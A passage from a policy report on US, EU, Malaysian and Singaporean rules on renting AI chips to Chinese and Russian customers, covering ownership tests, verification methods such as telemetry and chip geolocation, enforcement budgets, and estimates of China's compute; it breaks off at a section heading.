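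A better objection is that a listed firm can get below the threshold without giving up control. A firm that owns exactly half of a company need only sell one per cent of it to a friendly investor. A firm that owns all of a subsidiary would have to sell more than half, but could keep the right to appoint most of the directors. Exporters can at least check ownership, whereas control may depend on private agreements. BIS's willingness to trade the rule for minerals also makes the rule harder to present as essential to security, although the minerals matter to American defence too.

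The rule adds less for chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already restricts Chinese companies' subsidiaries whether or not BIS has listed the parent. Its effect would be greatest on affiliates of listed companies outside the embargoed countries. For example, because BIS listed Megaspeed in November 2026, any unlisted foreign company that Megaspeed half owns would become restricted once the rule returns.

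### Chinese-owned data centres in the United States

BIS's rules do not cover a Chinese company that buys chips in the United States and uses them there, because nothing leaves the country. Alibaba's cloud business has long operated data centres in Virginia and California. Two other agencies have some power over such sites.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can block or impose conditions on foreign purchases of American businesses. Its main test is control. The U.S. Treasury's *Covered control transaction* (2020) includes any deal that could give a foreigner control of a US business, even through a joint venture. Under the Treasury's *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, a joint venture counts only if a partner contributes an American business to it. A 2018 law also lets CFIUS review some property deals, as well as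 some stakes that fall short of control in businesses involved in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A Chinese firm that buys a data-centre company in Ohio therefore faces review, but one that buys an empty field and builds a data centre there generally does not, unless the land is near a military base or another sensitive site.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, has restricted China's three big state-owned carriers. It refused China Mobile permission to offer telecoms services in 2019, and in 2021 and 2022 it withdrew the permissions of the American subsidiaries of China Telecom and China Unicom. The companies could still run data centres, cloud services and points of presence, the sites where a carrier's equipment connects to other networks. TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech*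 found that China Telecom's American arm still listed eight points of presence.

On 30 April 2026 the FCC voted unanimously to advance a proposal that could close this gap. The Straits Times' *US considers new crackdown on Chinese telecom companies* (2026) reports that the proposal might bar the three carriers from operating data centres in the United States and forbid American carriers to connect with them. The ban on connections could be enough by itself to close the gap, since a data centre that cannot exchange traffic with American networks has little to offer customers there.

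American trade groups supported keeping the Chinese carriers out of telecoms services but opposed a broad ban on connections. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, said that banning even indirect links could end up "effectively walling us off from parts of the world", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trade Groups Don’t Want Broad Interconnection Ban for Chinese Firms* (2026). Cable companies objected to having to investigate the private ownership of every business partner, much as exporters object to the 50 per cent rule. China Telecom's subsidiary said it connected more than 30 American internet providers to China and nearby countries, and that losing those connections would raise the providers' costs and slow their traffic. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, calls the carriers' continued presence an "unregulated end run" around the agency's rules.

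The proposal had not removed the carriers by late 2026. In August the House committee on China found that all three were still present in American networks, and it asked Congress to give the FCC more power (Broadband Breakfast, *House Committee Wants More FCC Oversight of Chinese Firms*, 2026). A bill described in November would impose fines of $1 million a day (Scott, *Banned Chinese Telecoms Still Hold Data Center Footholds, Prompting $1M-A-Day Penalty Bill*, 2026).

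These measures address spying and sabotage but would do little about AI training. The FCC's list of companies that pose security risks covers makers of network equipment and the state carriers, whereas the Chinese companies that most want advanced chips are internet and AI firms. If ByteDance tried to buy an American cloud company outright, the deal would probably not pass CFIUS review. But a Chinese AI firm that builds or rents a data centre in Virginia faces neither that review nor the BIS limit on remote access.

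### One company under every test

Selat is a hypothetical company with its headquarters and a data centre in Johor Bahru. An American fund and a Shenzhen firm each own half of it. Selat installs 4,000 H100s in one hall and rents 800 of them to the Shenzhen firm. The table compares Selat's position with what it would be if the American fund held 51 per cent and the Shenzhen firm 49.

| Test | Shenzhen firm owns 50% | Shenzhen firm owns 49% |
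|---|---|---|
| Treasury programme, if the fund buys into an existing company | Prohibited, because Selat counts as Chinese and installs a supercomputer | Generally allowed |
| Treasury programme, if the two owners found Selat together | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| BIS headquarters test | Unclear, because neither owner has a majority | Passes |
| BIS licence for chips going to Malaysia | Needed, unless the fund counts as the ultimate parent | Not needed, if the fund is headquartered in the United States |
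| BIS limit on remote access | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 50 per cent rule, if the Shenzhen firm is on the Entity List | Restricted once the rule returns | Not automatically restricted |

The Treasury's result depends on the word "installs". The 4,000 chips provide about 268 petaflops in single precision, above the threshold. If the server maker set up the machines and Selat only paid for them, Selat could argue that it had bought a supercomputer without installing one. With fewer than about 3,000 chips and no AI development of its own, Selat would do no listed work, and the fund could invest without notifying anyone.

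The Treasury's October proposal could prohibit the investment solely because Selat developed a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian shops. Selling one per cent to the fund might not avoid the prohibition if the Shenzhen firm still directed the company.

BIS has not settled whether a company can have two ultimate parents under the headquarters test. If it can, Selat has a Chinese parent, which would mean that every chip needs a licence, and an American parent, which would exempt it from the licence requirement for Malaysia. BIS would presumably apply the restriction rather than the exemption. If Selat itself counts as a restricted company, its own use of the chips also counts towards the limit on remote access.

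That limit is the only BIS test that has the same result for both versions of the company. The 800 rented chips have an aggregate TPP of about 12.7 million, so Selat needs a licence whoever owns it. The Shenzhen firm uses only a fifth of the data centre, well below the share at which BIS would treat the firm as the real buyer.

The fund could solve most of these problems by buying the Shenzhen firm's entire stake, which part 850 allows. Selat would then have an American ultimate parent and could import H100s into Malaysia without a licence. It would still need a licence to keep renting 800 chips in Johor to the Shenzhen firm, but not to rent it 800 chips in Virginia.

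## Rules made by the European Union and by countries that host data centres

BIS controls foreign data centres through the American chips inside them, and lawyers dispute how much power that gives it over renting out those chips. A government can directly regulate rentals from data centres on its own territory. The European Union has done so since November 2025, but only for Russian customers. Malaysia and Singapore, whose companies have rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, have concentrated on where the chips go and whether traders describe them truthfully, and have largely left operators free to choose their customers.

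### The EU's ban on computing services for Russia

The EU's main trade sanctions on Russia are in Regulation 833/2014, which the member states expand every few months in numbered packages. Article 5n has banned some business services, such as accounting and management consulting, since June 2022. The October 2025 package added AI services, high-performance computing and quantum computing, according to Crowell & Moring's *EU adopts 19th sanctions package against Russia* (2025). The new bans took effect on 25 November 2025, including for existing contracts.

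The European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), a set of answers to companies' questions, explains the new terms. The banned AI services include access to a model that the provider hosts, such as a chatbot or code generator, and to platforms on which customers train, adapt or run their own models. The ban on high-performance computing covers time on supercomputers and the rental of servers or virtual machines with graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. The Commission says it aims to block access to "large-scale computational power", but it gives no minimum quantity. Read literally, the ban stops a German company from renting even one GPU to a Moscow retailer, whereas BIS's limit on remote access starts at 758 H100s.

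An EU company can generally still provide many other cloud services, such as storage or ordinary processors, to a private Russian firm. It may not use the cloud to deliver programs on a separate list, which covers business management, industrial design and some banking software. The rules are stricter for the Russian government, because a provider needs authorisation to supply it with any service that Article 5n does not already ban. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) relaxed these rules in April 2026 for services that Russian embassies in the EU strictly need. It also banned managed security services, such as outsourced protection against cyber attacks, from 25 May.

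### Branches, subsidiaries and who benefits

The computing ban covers the Russian government and organisations "established in Russia", but not private individuals. A Russian company's foreign branch counts as established in Russia because it is legally part of the company. A foreign subsidiary does not, even if the Russian parent owns all of it, unless the service is for the parent's benefit.

Suppose a Moscow bank has a subsidiary in Kazakhstan that rents 100 H100s from a Finnish cloud company. The rental is legal if the subsidiary uses the chips to detect fraud against its Kazakh customers, but illegal if it uses them to train a model for the bank to use in Moscow. The Finnish company may see no difference, since in both cases a Kazakh customer rents the same servers and runs its own software. Under BIS's headquarters test, the subsidiary would be a restricted company whatever it did with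 the chips, but 100 H100s would be far below the threshold for a licence. The EU is therefore stricter than the US about quantity and more lenient about ownership.

EU sanctions bind EU nationals anywhere in the world, companies formed under a member state's law and anyone doing business in the EU. The ban therefore covers a French engineer at a Moscow cloud company and a Russian bank's Austrian subsidiary that supplies computing power to its parent. The Commission says an EU company that serves Russian customers through a subsidiary outside the EU could be providing the service indirectly, which is also illegal. But a Malaysian company with no EU connection can rent GPUs to a Moscow bank without breaching EU law. The company would need a licence from BIS if the chips are American and the rental is large enough.

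### Exemptions and enforcement

The Commission's table of exceptions contains no automatic exemption for computing services, not even for a public-health emergency. A provider must get authorisation from the national authority in its member state before supplying these services. Authorities may grant it for purposes including humanitarian work, promoting democracy in Russia, civil nuclear energy and keeping critical health and safety systems running. They may also authorise services that Russians need to contribute to international open-source projects.

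The broadest exception covers Russian companies that a firm from the EU or a partner country owns or jointly controls. For example, a German carmaker could ask to keep supplying AI tools to its Russian subsidiary for that subsidiary's exclusive use.

Authorities must decide each case separately. The Commission notes that EU law has no general authorisations covering a whole sector, which the American and British systems allow. An authorisation is also valid only in the country that issued it, so a company serving the same customer from Ireland and Germany needs one from each.

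Member states also enforce the regulation. It prohibits deliberate evasion, but a provider is not liable if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules. This resembles the EAR's knowledge standard before November 2026. For GPU rentals, the EU has no equivalent of BIS's new presumption that a supplier knows it is breaking the rules if a data centre will not answer its questions.

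### China, Britain and Japan

The EU has no comparable ban on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Its July 2026 package added companies in mainland China and Hong Kong to a list of companies that support Russia's military industry (Council of the EU, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014*, 2026). Being listed tightens restrictions on selling them goods and technology with military uses. But because these companies are not established in Russia, a listed Shenzhen company could apparently still rent GPUs in Frankfurt, provided that no Russian organisation benefited.

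Another EU measure limits suppliers instead of customers. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) reports that the Council excluded "high-risk vendors" from the supply chains of AI gigafactories, the very large AI data centres that the EU plans to help finance. The EU can also own a share of the gigafactories' computing time and pass it on to European start-ups. Neither provision stops a private data centre in Sweden from renting 5,000 H100s to a company in Hangzhou, though the American rule requires a licence for that deal.

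A computing ban on China would also cost the EU much more than the ban on Russia, because China is still one of the EU's largest trading partners. Years of sanctions had already cut trade with Russia before the computing ban.

British and Japanese export laws cover goods, as well as software and technology sent electronically. A tenant who logs in to rented chips normally receives none of these, so the argument BIS made in 2009 seems to apply to both systems. Neither government appears to have published a rule that requires a licence just for renting out computing power. Britain can restrict technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction, which might cover a rental if the provider knew of such a purpose. Japan has restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, a trade that matters to China, since 2023. But a data centre in Osaka can apparently take a Chinese tenant without government approval,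 though, like the Swedish one, it would have to consider BIS's rule.

### Malaysia's permits and its planned disclosure law

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for the export, re-export, transhipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips, as Tan describes. It does not require a licence to import them. It also does not require data centres to disclose their users, although industry estimates reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* suggest that Chinese demand accounts for about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity.

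The permit therefore applies only when a chip leaves its data centre for another country. A company could bring 10,000 H100s into Johor and rent them to ByteDance without asking the Malaysian government. Smugglers are unlikely to apply for a permit, but the requirement gives customs officers a legal reason to stop a shipment that lacks one.

On 12 November 2026, reporters asked Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. Johari said that if the company had bought GPUs for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). The next day his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country.

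Johari also announced plans for a law that would make data centres disclose who operates them, where they are, how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), he said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. The Digital Ministry was reviewing whether existing laws could be used against such re-exports. The review is puzzling unless the shipments took place before the ban on moving the chips out without a permit, which had been in force for 16 months.

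Comparing chip imports with power use could expose a data centre that has imported thousands of chips but uses almost no electricity, though smaller discrepancies would be hard to detect. At the ratio of chips to power that Humain expects in Saudi Arabia, a site using 100 megawatts could run some 43,000 chips. Removing 2,000 of them would cut consumption by less than 5 per cent, and a month of lower demand could just as easily cause that drop. Serial numbers would help inspectors more, but Johari did not say whether data centres would have to report them.

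Later in November he narrowed the plan to GPUs under US export controls, The Straits Times reported. He also said the ministry would collect information about customers under the new requirements. The analyst Royce Tan recommended a confidential reporting system that would let the authorities identify the affected data centres without exposing commercial secrets. The government expects to present the bill to Parliament in 2027. Operators with Chinese tenants must therefore meet BIS's February deadline before Malaysia has its own system for identifying them.

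### Singapore's enforcement against false declarations

Singapore's position is different because most of the chips its companies buy are shipped directly to other countries. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November 2026 that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will act against companies that use Singapore to circumvent them or that break its own laws. Its Megaspeed inquiry, for example, concerned possible false declarations. Singapore can therefore act against a trader who lies about where servers are going, but one who truthfully declares that they are going to a data centre in Johor with a Chinese tenant has apparently broken no Singaporean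 law, even if BIS objects to the sale.

Singapore does help American officials with checks, and it arranged for BIS to inspect Megaspeed's site in June 2025. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said that Singapore learned of BIS's interest in the company only around then, about four months after opening its own inquiry (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*). The American investigation had begun in 2024, so the two governments investigated the company separately for several months.

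Wong said he was less concerned about losing some of the transshipment trade than about the chips that Singapore's own companies and data centres use. The government tracks these chips, and he said it knows "exactly how they are deployed". This is a stronger claim than Malaysia can make, though it concerns far fewer chips.

The telecoms company Singtel is an example of how the new American licence requirement could affect such users. Its GPU rental business serves mainly Singaporean public bodies and researchers, and has installed 4 of its planned 6 megawatts of capacity, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. If its next chips use as much power as Humain's, the remaining 2 megawatts would run fewer than 900 of them. Singtel expects little disruption, but it will work with the government to get licences.

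The day after the announcement, Teo spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for Singapore to keep its access to American technology, and Teo welcomed BIS's plan to brief companies (CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). Singapore thus sought easier terms under the American rule and did not announce its own customer checks.

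### What the host governments want

Malaysia has a large financial interest in keeping both American and Chinese customers. Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion). The United States was the largest foreign investor across all sectors, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with about RM38 billion each. Only 55 of the 117 approved data-centre projects were operating by November, so much of the expected business still depends on investors' confidence. Singapore, where about 6,000 American companies operate, also wants to protect its reputation as a trusted place to trade.

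Malaysia and Singapore avoid naming China in their measures. Malaysia's permit applies to American chips going to any country, and Singapore's laws on false declarations apply to every trader. The two governments can therefore cooperate with the United States without declaring Chinese companies unwelcome. An operator that has to turn away a Chinese tenant can cite an American rule as the reason.

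The governments also want to avoid the penalties that BIS has threatened against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's decision to limit its planned disclosures to US-controlled GPUs suggests that satisfying Washington is a main purpose of the law. But cooperation may not keep the market balanced between the United States and China. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand for Malaysian data centres to remain strong but shift towards American customers and operators without Chinese links, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026).

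### Who has to identify the customer

| Rule | Who must check or report | What they must establish |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on computing services for Russia | The company providing the service | Whether the customer is established in Russia, or a Russian organisation benefits |
| US rule of November 2026 | The data centre checks its tenants, and the chip supplier checks how it does so | Who owns or controls the tenants, where their parents are headquartered and how much computing power they use |
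| Malaysia's 2025 permit | The company moving the chips | What is leaving the country, but not who used it there |
| Malaysia's planned law | The data centre reports to the government | The operator, its US-controlled chips and its power use, and possibly its customers |
| Singapore's laws on false declarations | The trader | Whether its own statements about the goods are true |

The EU puts the duty on the company closest to the customer, which can ask questions before it opens an account and cut off access later. That company does not have to justify its checks unless it applies for an authorisation or the authorities investigate. Under the BIS rules, the chip supplier also reviews the data centre's checks. The supplier is further from the tenants, but it can withhold the next shipment, which may worry an operator in Johor more than a fine from a foreign government.

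Malaysia could compel local companies to hand over their records, which neither a chip supplier nor BIS can easily do. Some relevant information was already available there. Tan reports, partly from Malaysian company filings, that Megaspeed owned Speedmatrix and that a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba had financed the business, taking Speedmatrix's computer equipment as collateral. Those facts do not prove who was using the chips, but they would have given an official a reason to ask.

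## What checks can detect and whether the rules have reduced access

Every rule on renting out chips depends on what a data centre can learn about its customers. Operators already keep many useful records for billing and running the hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help governments regulate AI, used privacy policies and interviews with providers to assess what each kind of record reveals and how easily a customer can falsify it.

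| Record | What it can show | Do providers hold it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | The most computing the customer can have done | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | Yes | Partly, probably with slower results |
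| Activity of each chip | The same, in more detail | Some do | Partly, probably with slower results |
| The customer's code and data | What the customer is building | No | Not relevant, since providers do not look |

### Identity, ownership and resale

Identity is the easiest part of these records for a dishonest customer to falsify. For a small account, the provider may have only a name, a payment card and the internet addresses used to log in. But few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so providers can afford to investigate those few thoroughly. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests copying banks, which may commission intelligence reports on the owners of their riskiest clients. If an H100 rented for $2 an hour, a customer at BIS's threshold of 758 chips would pay about $1.1 million a month, enough to justify such a report.

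Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, review checks that BIS or companies could introduce within about a year. They rate one of these, commercial software that searches company filings for links to restricted owners, as moderately effective. The software can miss an owner hidden behind several companies if its data are incomplete or out of date, and it shows the customer's owners only at the time of the search. If a Singaporean start-up is sold to a Shenzhen group a year into its rental contract, it becomes a restricted company, but the data centre will find out only if it checks again or the start-up reports the sale.

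Customers who buy through a reseller are harder to identify, since the operator's records may name only the reseller. Chip sellers have a similar problem. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers or a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it impractical to follow every chip through this network. They would use shipping documents mainly to confirm that American companies are not selling directly to barred customers.

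An operator also cannot tell how much computing a customer rents from other operators. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. BIS's 2024 identity-check proposal encouraged such sharing but did not require it. Sharing would mean telling competitors about clients, which many of the operators' confidentiality agreements probably forbid.

### What billing records and hardware readings reveal

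Billing records limit what a customer can have done, whatever software it ran:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of use

Even at peak speed, for example, 758 H100s working at 16-bit precision cannot perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. An operator can therefore rule out a training run of that size without inspecting the tenant's software, but it cannot tell whether the tenant trained one model, trained 50 small ones or ran a chatbot.

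Hardware readings can help distinguish training a model from running a finished one, known as inference. Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how to change each weight to reduce the errors, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. The chip then updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. A large training run also keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic between them and little traffic to the internet.

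In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* concluded that providers could probably recognise large training runs from such signs. It cited programs that had distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95 per cent accuracy. But the researchers who tested those programs had mostly generated the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and the paper doubted that the results would carry over to commercial data centres. It also warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

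Researchers in two 2026 tests also tried to fool the detectors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips produce in normal operation, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their program separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy without seeing any code or data. It missed about 1 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other runs as training.

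A 3 per cent false alarm rate can still create a lot of work. If a provider checked 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were training, the program would catch about 99 of those and wrongly flag about 300 others. About three in four alarms would be false, so someone would have to check each alarm before reporting a customer.

Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training in 20 ways and tested each disguise on a version of the program built without examples of it. Accuracy averaged 92.2 per cent, but it fell below 90 per cent for five disguises and to 43 per cent for the hardest.

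These readings pass through software that the data centre controls, so they are more useful to an operator checking a tenant than to BIS checking an operator, unless the chip's hardware protects them from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this software by clamping a probe around an H200's power cables. Their program used 930 five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before.

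They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. For each disguise, they prepared a detection program with examples of the other three. The program caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent after they added a rule aimed at that disguise. The main limitations are that they tested a single chip and that someone has to install the probe inside the data centre and guard it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for signs of activity in a chip's timing and memory behaviour, for cases where an inspector trusts neither the chip nor the computer it is in. Monfared and colleagues present this as a complement to other checks.

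The tests are small compared with the clusters that BIS regulates. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, whereas the limit on remote access starts at 758 H100s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may also become hard for a detector to distinguish, because developers increasingly improve a model's answers by using more compute when it runs.

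BIS's threshold counts the computing power a restricted company can use, whatever the company does with it, so operators can apply it using billing records alone. They would need to identify the type of work only in special cases, such as the exception for recommender systems. Neither 2026 test involved distinguishing a system that ranks videos from one that writes captions for them. Rahman and Tajdari describe another tool, WAVE, that distinguishes kinds of inference with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but its measurements slow the work by a factor of at least 13.

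None of these readings shows what a model is for, because training a military planning system looks much like training a translator. A provider can ask for a declaration of use and compare it with the customer's known business, but Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as weak because a front company can have a plausible business. They add that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute. A customer with such a use could stay below any threshold designed to catch large training runs.

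### Nvidia's location requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to track where its chips are. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that the requirement applies to "neoclouds", specialist companies that rent out AI chips. They must install Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies a chip's identity and location for Commerce Department audits.

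Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 as optional software. It can collect internet addresses and timestamps, which help to locate a machine, but has "no kill switch", according to Geo News' *New Nvidia software to help trace AI chips' location*. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026 as a free service that also monitors the chips' health (Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026)). It covers more than 100,000 chips, less than three times the number ByteDance planned to use in one Malaysian cluster. Nvidia will also inspect some sites after delivery, but it has not said what happens to a cloud company that fails to comply (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

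Internet addresses are weak evidence of location. Avellar and Grunewald describe a stronger method that measures signal delay, as BIS suggested under the Diffusion Rule. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers using a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a Singapore server in less than 38 milliseconds. Researchers have tried the method on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the method.

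A slow reply proves little, because congestion or an indirect route can delay a signal. The method does not work on chips in transit, and a determined owner may be able to distort the timing. But it is cheap by the estimates Avellar and Grunewald cite, which are less than $1 million to develop the software and at most $12.5 million a year to run the servers. A suspicious result could prompt an inspection.

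Inspections can also fail. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a 2026 indictment alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro helped smuggle chips to China and that the scheme used non-working replicas with the original serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. They suggest that BIS could instead pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy within a day or two. Data centres already replace chips that break, so occasional requests would not disrupt them much.

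Location tracking could detect someone moving a server from Johor to Shanghai, but it would not show who uses a server that stays in Johor. All four rental arrangements in Southeast Asia that journalists described would pass a location check, as long as none of the chips had gone on to China. Rahman and Tajdari therefore argue that regulators need to know what chips are being used for as well as where they are; knowing both would still not identify the tenant.

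Nvidia also said it would apply BIS's November rule worldwide and support efforts to write it into law. That commitment matters more for remote access than the tracking tool does, because Nvidia would have to ask cloud companies about their customers.

### BIS's staff and budget

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces controls on products ranging from machine tools to chip software. Its enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions for the 2026 financial year, including 25 officials stationed abroad, according to the BIS head's July testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). Kessler said the staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average load at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent.

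In the 2025 financial year BIS completed 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, and officers based at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of them (Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*). These checks covered every kind of controlled product. Malaysia alone has approved 117 data-centre projects. An inspector can confirm that a data centre has the right number of chips without learning who rents them.

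With this staff, BIS increased the penalties it won from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The recent cases that Kessler highlighted involved chipmaking equipment, design software, microelectronics and smuggled servers. None involved renting out computing power, which BIS could hardly have prosecuted before it announced its interpretation of the law in November.

The administration requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, up from $235 million in 2026. The request includes $301 million and 669 positions for enforcement, with 65 officials abroad (Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). A Senate draft would provide $414.2 million in total (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). BIS has not received the increase, although the financial year began in October. A stopgap law keeps spending at 2026 levels until 11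 December, and the White House is preparing for an extension to 31 March (Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026)). If Congress agrees to the extension, BIS will still be funded at the 2026 level on 17 February 2027, the licence deadline for existing rentals.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore want BIS to accredit private auditors who would inspect data centres and review their customer checks. Auditors could inspect many more sites than 25 officials can. BIS would need to guard against conflicts of interest, since an auditor paid by the company it inspects has a reason to be lenient.

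### How much compute Chinese developers have

The best available estimates suggest that China has a few million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures a chip's peak speed relative to that of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity and reached about 2.7 million. A follow-up in ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs and reached 2.8 million. Its author had not seen the first figure, but cautioned that both could contain errors that happen to cancel out.

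Smuggling is one of the largest uncertainties. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. Five American companies then owned 71 per cent of the world compute that Epoch AI tracked. UBS analysts put the capital spending of China's leading internet companies at about $57 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth as much as their American peers (Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*).

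Chinese executives say the shortage of compute hurts their companies. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies devoted huge amounts of compute to research while "we are stretched thin" just serving customers. He put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, said the gap might be widening.

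Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported one analyst's suggestion that the executives made such statements to lobby Beijing to let them buy H200s. Tang was more optimistic in June. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model available, in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

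The models are better evidence than the statements. For some time, the leading Chinese models have been only about six months behind the American ones, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. That is a small gap for an industry with so much less compute. Techniques that save compute, including those that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published, help to explain it, as does distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one's output. A follower can also learn from the leader's products, which makes catching up easier than leading. A shortage of compute could therefore hold back original research at Chinese laboratories more than a comparison of released models suggests.

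Chinese chips do not fill the gap. Huawei's most powerful AI chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and to trail Nvidia's chips by three to four years until at least 2030. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing a type that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only about a fifth of its output is usable.

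### The effects of the sales ban and the rental limits

The six-month gap developed while Chinese companies were still getting a lot of compute despite the ban on sales. Hindustan Times cites an Institute for Progress estimate that these companies get nearly a quarter of their compute by renting it remotely and another fifth from smuggled chips. If that is right, more than two-fifths of their compute came through routes the ban did not stop. We therefore cannot infer from the narrow gap how a well-enforced ban would work, or from the remaining shortage that this ban was effective enough.

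The American ban made compute in China scarcer and more expensive, though Beijing's own restrictions on H200 imports also contributed to the shortage. In October 2026, a rack of B300 chips reportedly sold there for nearly five times its international price, the clearest sign that smuggling and rental had not met demand.

The rental limits have been in force only since 19 November 2026, and operators with existing Chinese tenants have until February to get licences. So far the evidence of their effect is mainly warnings and postponed deals, such as the halted loan for ByteDance's Malaysian cluster. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay Tencent's next models (CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Investors can hold Lau to that forecast, but it also gives Tencent an excuse if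 its models are late for other reasons.

The paused deals concern chips that had not yet been installed, so they do not show that Chinese companies have lost computing power they were already renting. The pauses also have several possible causes. BIS imposed its licence requirement on four Southeast Asian countries in the same rule and blacklisted Megaspeed days later, and Nvidia had meanwhile tightened its own sales policy. A bank that refuses a loan in Johor may be reacting to any of these.

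Delays in training would become visible in 2027 at the earliest. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have stockpiled many advanced Nvidia chips, while smaller developers without stockpiles, such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, are more exposed to the limits. If the smaller developers fall behind the larger companies, that would suggest the limits are working, although the smaller ones also have less money and must keep releasing new models to raise more.

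### The case that rental limits help

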